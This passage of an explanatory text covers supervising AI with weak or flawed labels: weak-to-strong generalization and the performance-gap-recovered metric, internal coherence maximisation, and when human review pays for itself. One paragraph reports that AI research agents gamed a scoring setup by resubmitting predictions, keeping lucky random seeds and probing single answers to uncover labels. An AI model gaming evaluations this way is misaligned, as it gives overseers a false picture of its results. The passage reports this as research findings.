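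Revel and colleagues conclude that the two systems share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from people's. They attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy data, in which case the AI systems may often have been right. But the reward model also disagreed with human choices more often when the researchers rewrote answers in a more positive tone. Two AI systems that agree may share a bias, as human judges may, so only reference labels can show whether they are right.

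### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model trained on flawed judgements doesn't necessarily copy all their flaws. A capable model may already be able to recognise a correct answer, in which case even poor judgements can train it to use that ability. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human judges and a larger model as the student. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples and trained the large model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to get an approximate upper limit on its performance, which they call the *strong ceiling*.

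Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that reaches 62% has a PGR of 0.1. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On ordinary language tasks, a model of GPT-4's size typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from one of GPT-2's size. An extra training term that reinforced the student's confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Reward models trained on ChatGPT's comparison data did much worse, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

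Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open question, but their experiments offer two clues. One is that the students learned their supervisors' errors. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell before one full pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training for too long.

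The other clue is that the quality people were judging may not have been salient to the student, meaning prominent in how it represents text. The researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without telling it which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. Adding stopping at the best moment brought the PGR to about 30–40%, so most of the gap remained even with help from correct labels.

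Human supervisors could be harder to improve on than small models. Language models learn from human writing, which makes them good at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong. A student could therefore learn to predict the judge's choice more easily than to identify the better answer. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and also that their models may have seen similar tasks, with human answers, in their original training. They did not train a policy against the reward models, so the results don't show how well those models would remain accurate under optimisation pressure.

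### Weak supervision in 2026

Anthropic returned to the problem in 2026 and had AI agents do the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

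That figure probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some trained many versions of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed their prediction for a single question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers disqualified the cheating they detected.

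New tasks are a better test of these methods. The best method had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on checking maths solutions and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data, it improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise.

The method that failed to transfer, which resembles Dawid and Skene's, estimates how likely the weak supervisor is to be wrong about each pair and uses the strong model's preference to correct the label. On Anthropic's data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that they elicited these preferences too crudely, by having the model answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

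Student reward models can also appear to have learned a general preference when they have learned patterns specific to one dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on one set of comparisons and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the harmlessness data it had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset.

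A proposed penalty keeps the student's internal representation of each answer close to what it was before training. For students trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, the penalty raised the lead over the supervisor on another helpfulness dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was the best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained with it did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on a new dataset.

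Le and colleagues also show why PGR must be interpreted carefully. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5%, which a gain of 1.23 points would produce if the supervisor and ceiling were only 0.08 points apart. Developers should report the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling alongside the ratio.

This method still depends on human judgement. People have to supply the weak labels, and somebody needs reliable labels on similar tasks to check whether the student is more accurate than the weak labels. The PGR can't be calculated on a task where nobody has reliable labels.

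### Eliciting labels from a model's own consistency

Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels only as a baseline for a method that does without a supervisor altogether. Their algorithm, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together well in the view of a model that has had no training on human feedback. It scores a labelled dataset D by

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

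P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels in these predictions. I(D) counts the contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

Suppose the dataset contains two claims, "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code", together with the reverse of each. If honesty is labelled as more harmless than lying, the model will predict that writing correct code is labelled as more harmless than cheating. Labelling both claims false and their reverses true therefore scores well, because all four labels follow from one idea that the model already has.

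Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a "temperature" that decreases over time.
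5. Repeat from step 2.

The fourth step lets the search escape from a bad start. With the researchers' settings, the search accepts a change that lowers U by 1 about 90% of the time at the first iteration and 46% at the thousandth. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on different labels, in per cent.

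| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Telling an author's gender from a blog post | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The third row's apparent improvement over human judgement may only reflect less random error. Each human label used in training came from one person, while the test used the majority verdict of four. A method that removed one person's random errors would therefore do better on this test even if it kept every bias the four people shared. The last row is stronger evidence of an improvement, because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Five people who tried the gender task were right only 60%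 of the time.

Wen and colleagues also trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model fitted to ICM labels and the other using one fitted to Anthropic's usual human labels. The two scored about equally well on average. The ICM version scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. The scores came from one of Anthropic's own reward models, so they don't show which assistant people would have preferred or which made fewer convincing mistakes.

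### Preferences the model does not already have

ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a judge who always prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to choose the better of two poems. ICM matched the judge's preferences no better than chance. The model has a concept of a good poem, but nothing in the poems or the question connects that concept with the sun. The same problem arises with a company's new refund policy. The model has never seen the policy, so making its judgements consistent with each other can't reveal it, and a person has to supply it.

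*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains theoretically when methods like ICM succeed. These methods favour the set of labels that is most probable overall under the pretrained model, so they work when the model's predictions are already close to the truth.

A more dangerous failure occurs when the model finds a coherent idea other than the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction to one at random. In some pairs, a character in the prompt agreed with that solution, and in others the solution had extra punctuation. The more salient the distraction was to the model, the worse the methods they tested did at finding the correct solution. Most methods also sorted politicians' statements by political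 leaning, even when the question in the prompt was about factual accuracy.

They tested a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, rather than ICM itself, along with several other techniques. One of these was training on easy questions in the hope that the skill would carry over to hard ones. None of the methods was reliable. They also had trouble when nearly all the training examples were correct, and when some questions had no objective answer. Combining several methods helped only partly.

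These findings matter for human judgement because what people believe is a salient idea. On questions most people get wrong, labels based on what people would say may be just as consistent with each other as labels based on what is true. The model could then reproduce the judges' systematic errors without having seen any of their choices.

Wen and colleagues expect that people will still write the principles the model should apply and will check that it interprets them as intended. Developers could check this with a small set of reference labels that includes cases where the popular answer is wrong and cases where the true answer is unpopular with one political side.

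### Choosing a signal

Developers should start with an automatic check if one covers what they care about. They can estimate its errors by having experts examine samples of the outputs it accepts and rejects. Tests may check whether a program works but not whether it is secure or readable, so developers may need a second signal for those qualities. They should also set aside problems that the policy almost never solves, or review its rare apparent successes on them by hand, because false acceptances are most likely to outnumber correct ones on those problems.

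Without such a check, the choice depends on whether experts agree on what a good answer contains. If they do, they can write rubrics, and an AI judge can apply them at low cost. If a rubric for each request would cost too much, broad principles and AI feedback are reasonable, as long as reference labels show that the AI judge makes few serious errors. If experts disagree because they want different things, human comparisons are still the most direct evidence, as long as developers record who preferred what. An AI judge or ICM would resolve the disagreement according to the model's own biases.

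If experts disagree because a question is too hard for them, weak supervision and ICM are worth trying, but nobody has shown that either works reliably on such questions. Developers can use sandwiching to test both methods on questions that experts can answer. The results may not carry over to harder questions, where a popular mistake may be more salient than the truth.

The cost of a false acceptance determines how much human review to add. Suppose a fraction q of the accepted outputs is wrong, a reviewer catches a fraction s of those, a review costs c and each false acceptance does L worth of harm. Review pays for itself when

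q × s × L > c.

If 10% of accepted medical answers are wrong, a doctor catches two thirds of them and each review costs £20, reviewing every accepted answer is worthwhile if a false acceptance costs more than £300. In training, this cost, L, should include the harm from later answers in which the policy repeats the mistake, so it can be much larger than the harm from one answer. If even experts can't spot the errors, the share caught, s, is close to zero and review will not pay for itself. Developers can leave such tasks out of the training data, but users may still bring them to the finished system.
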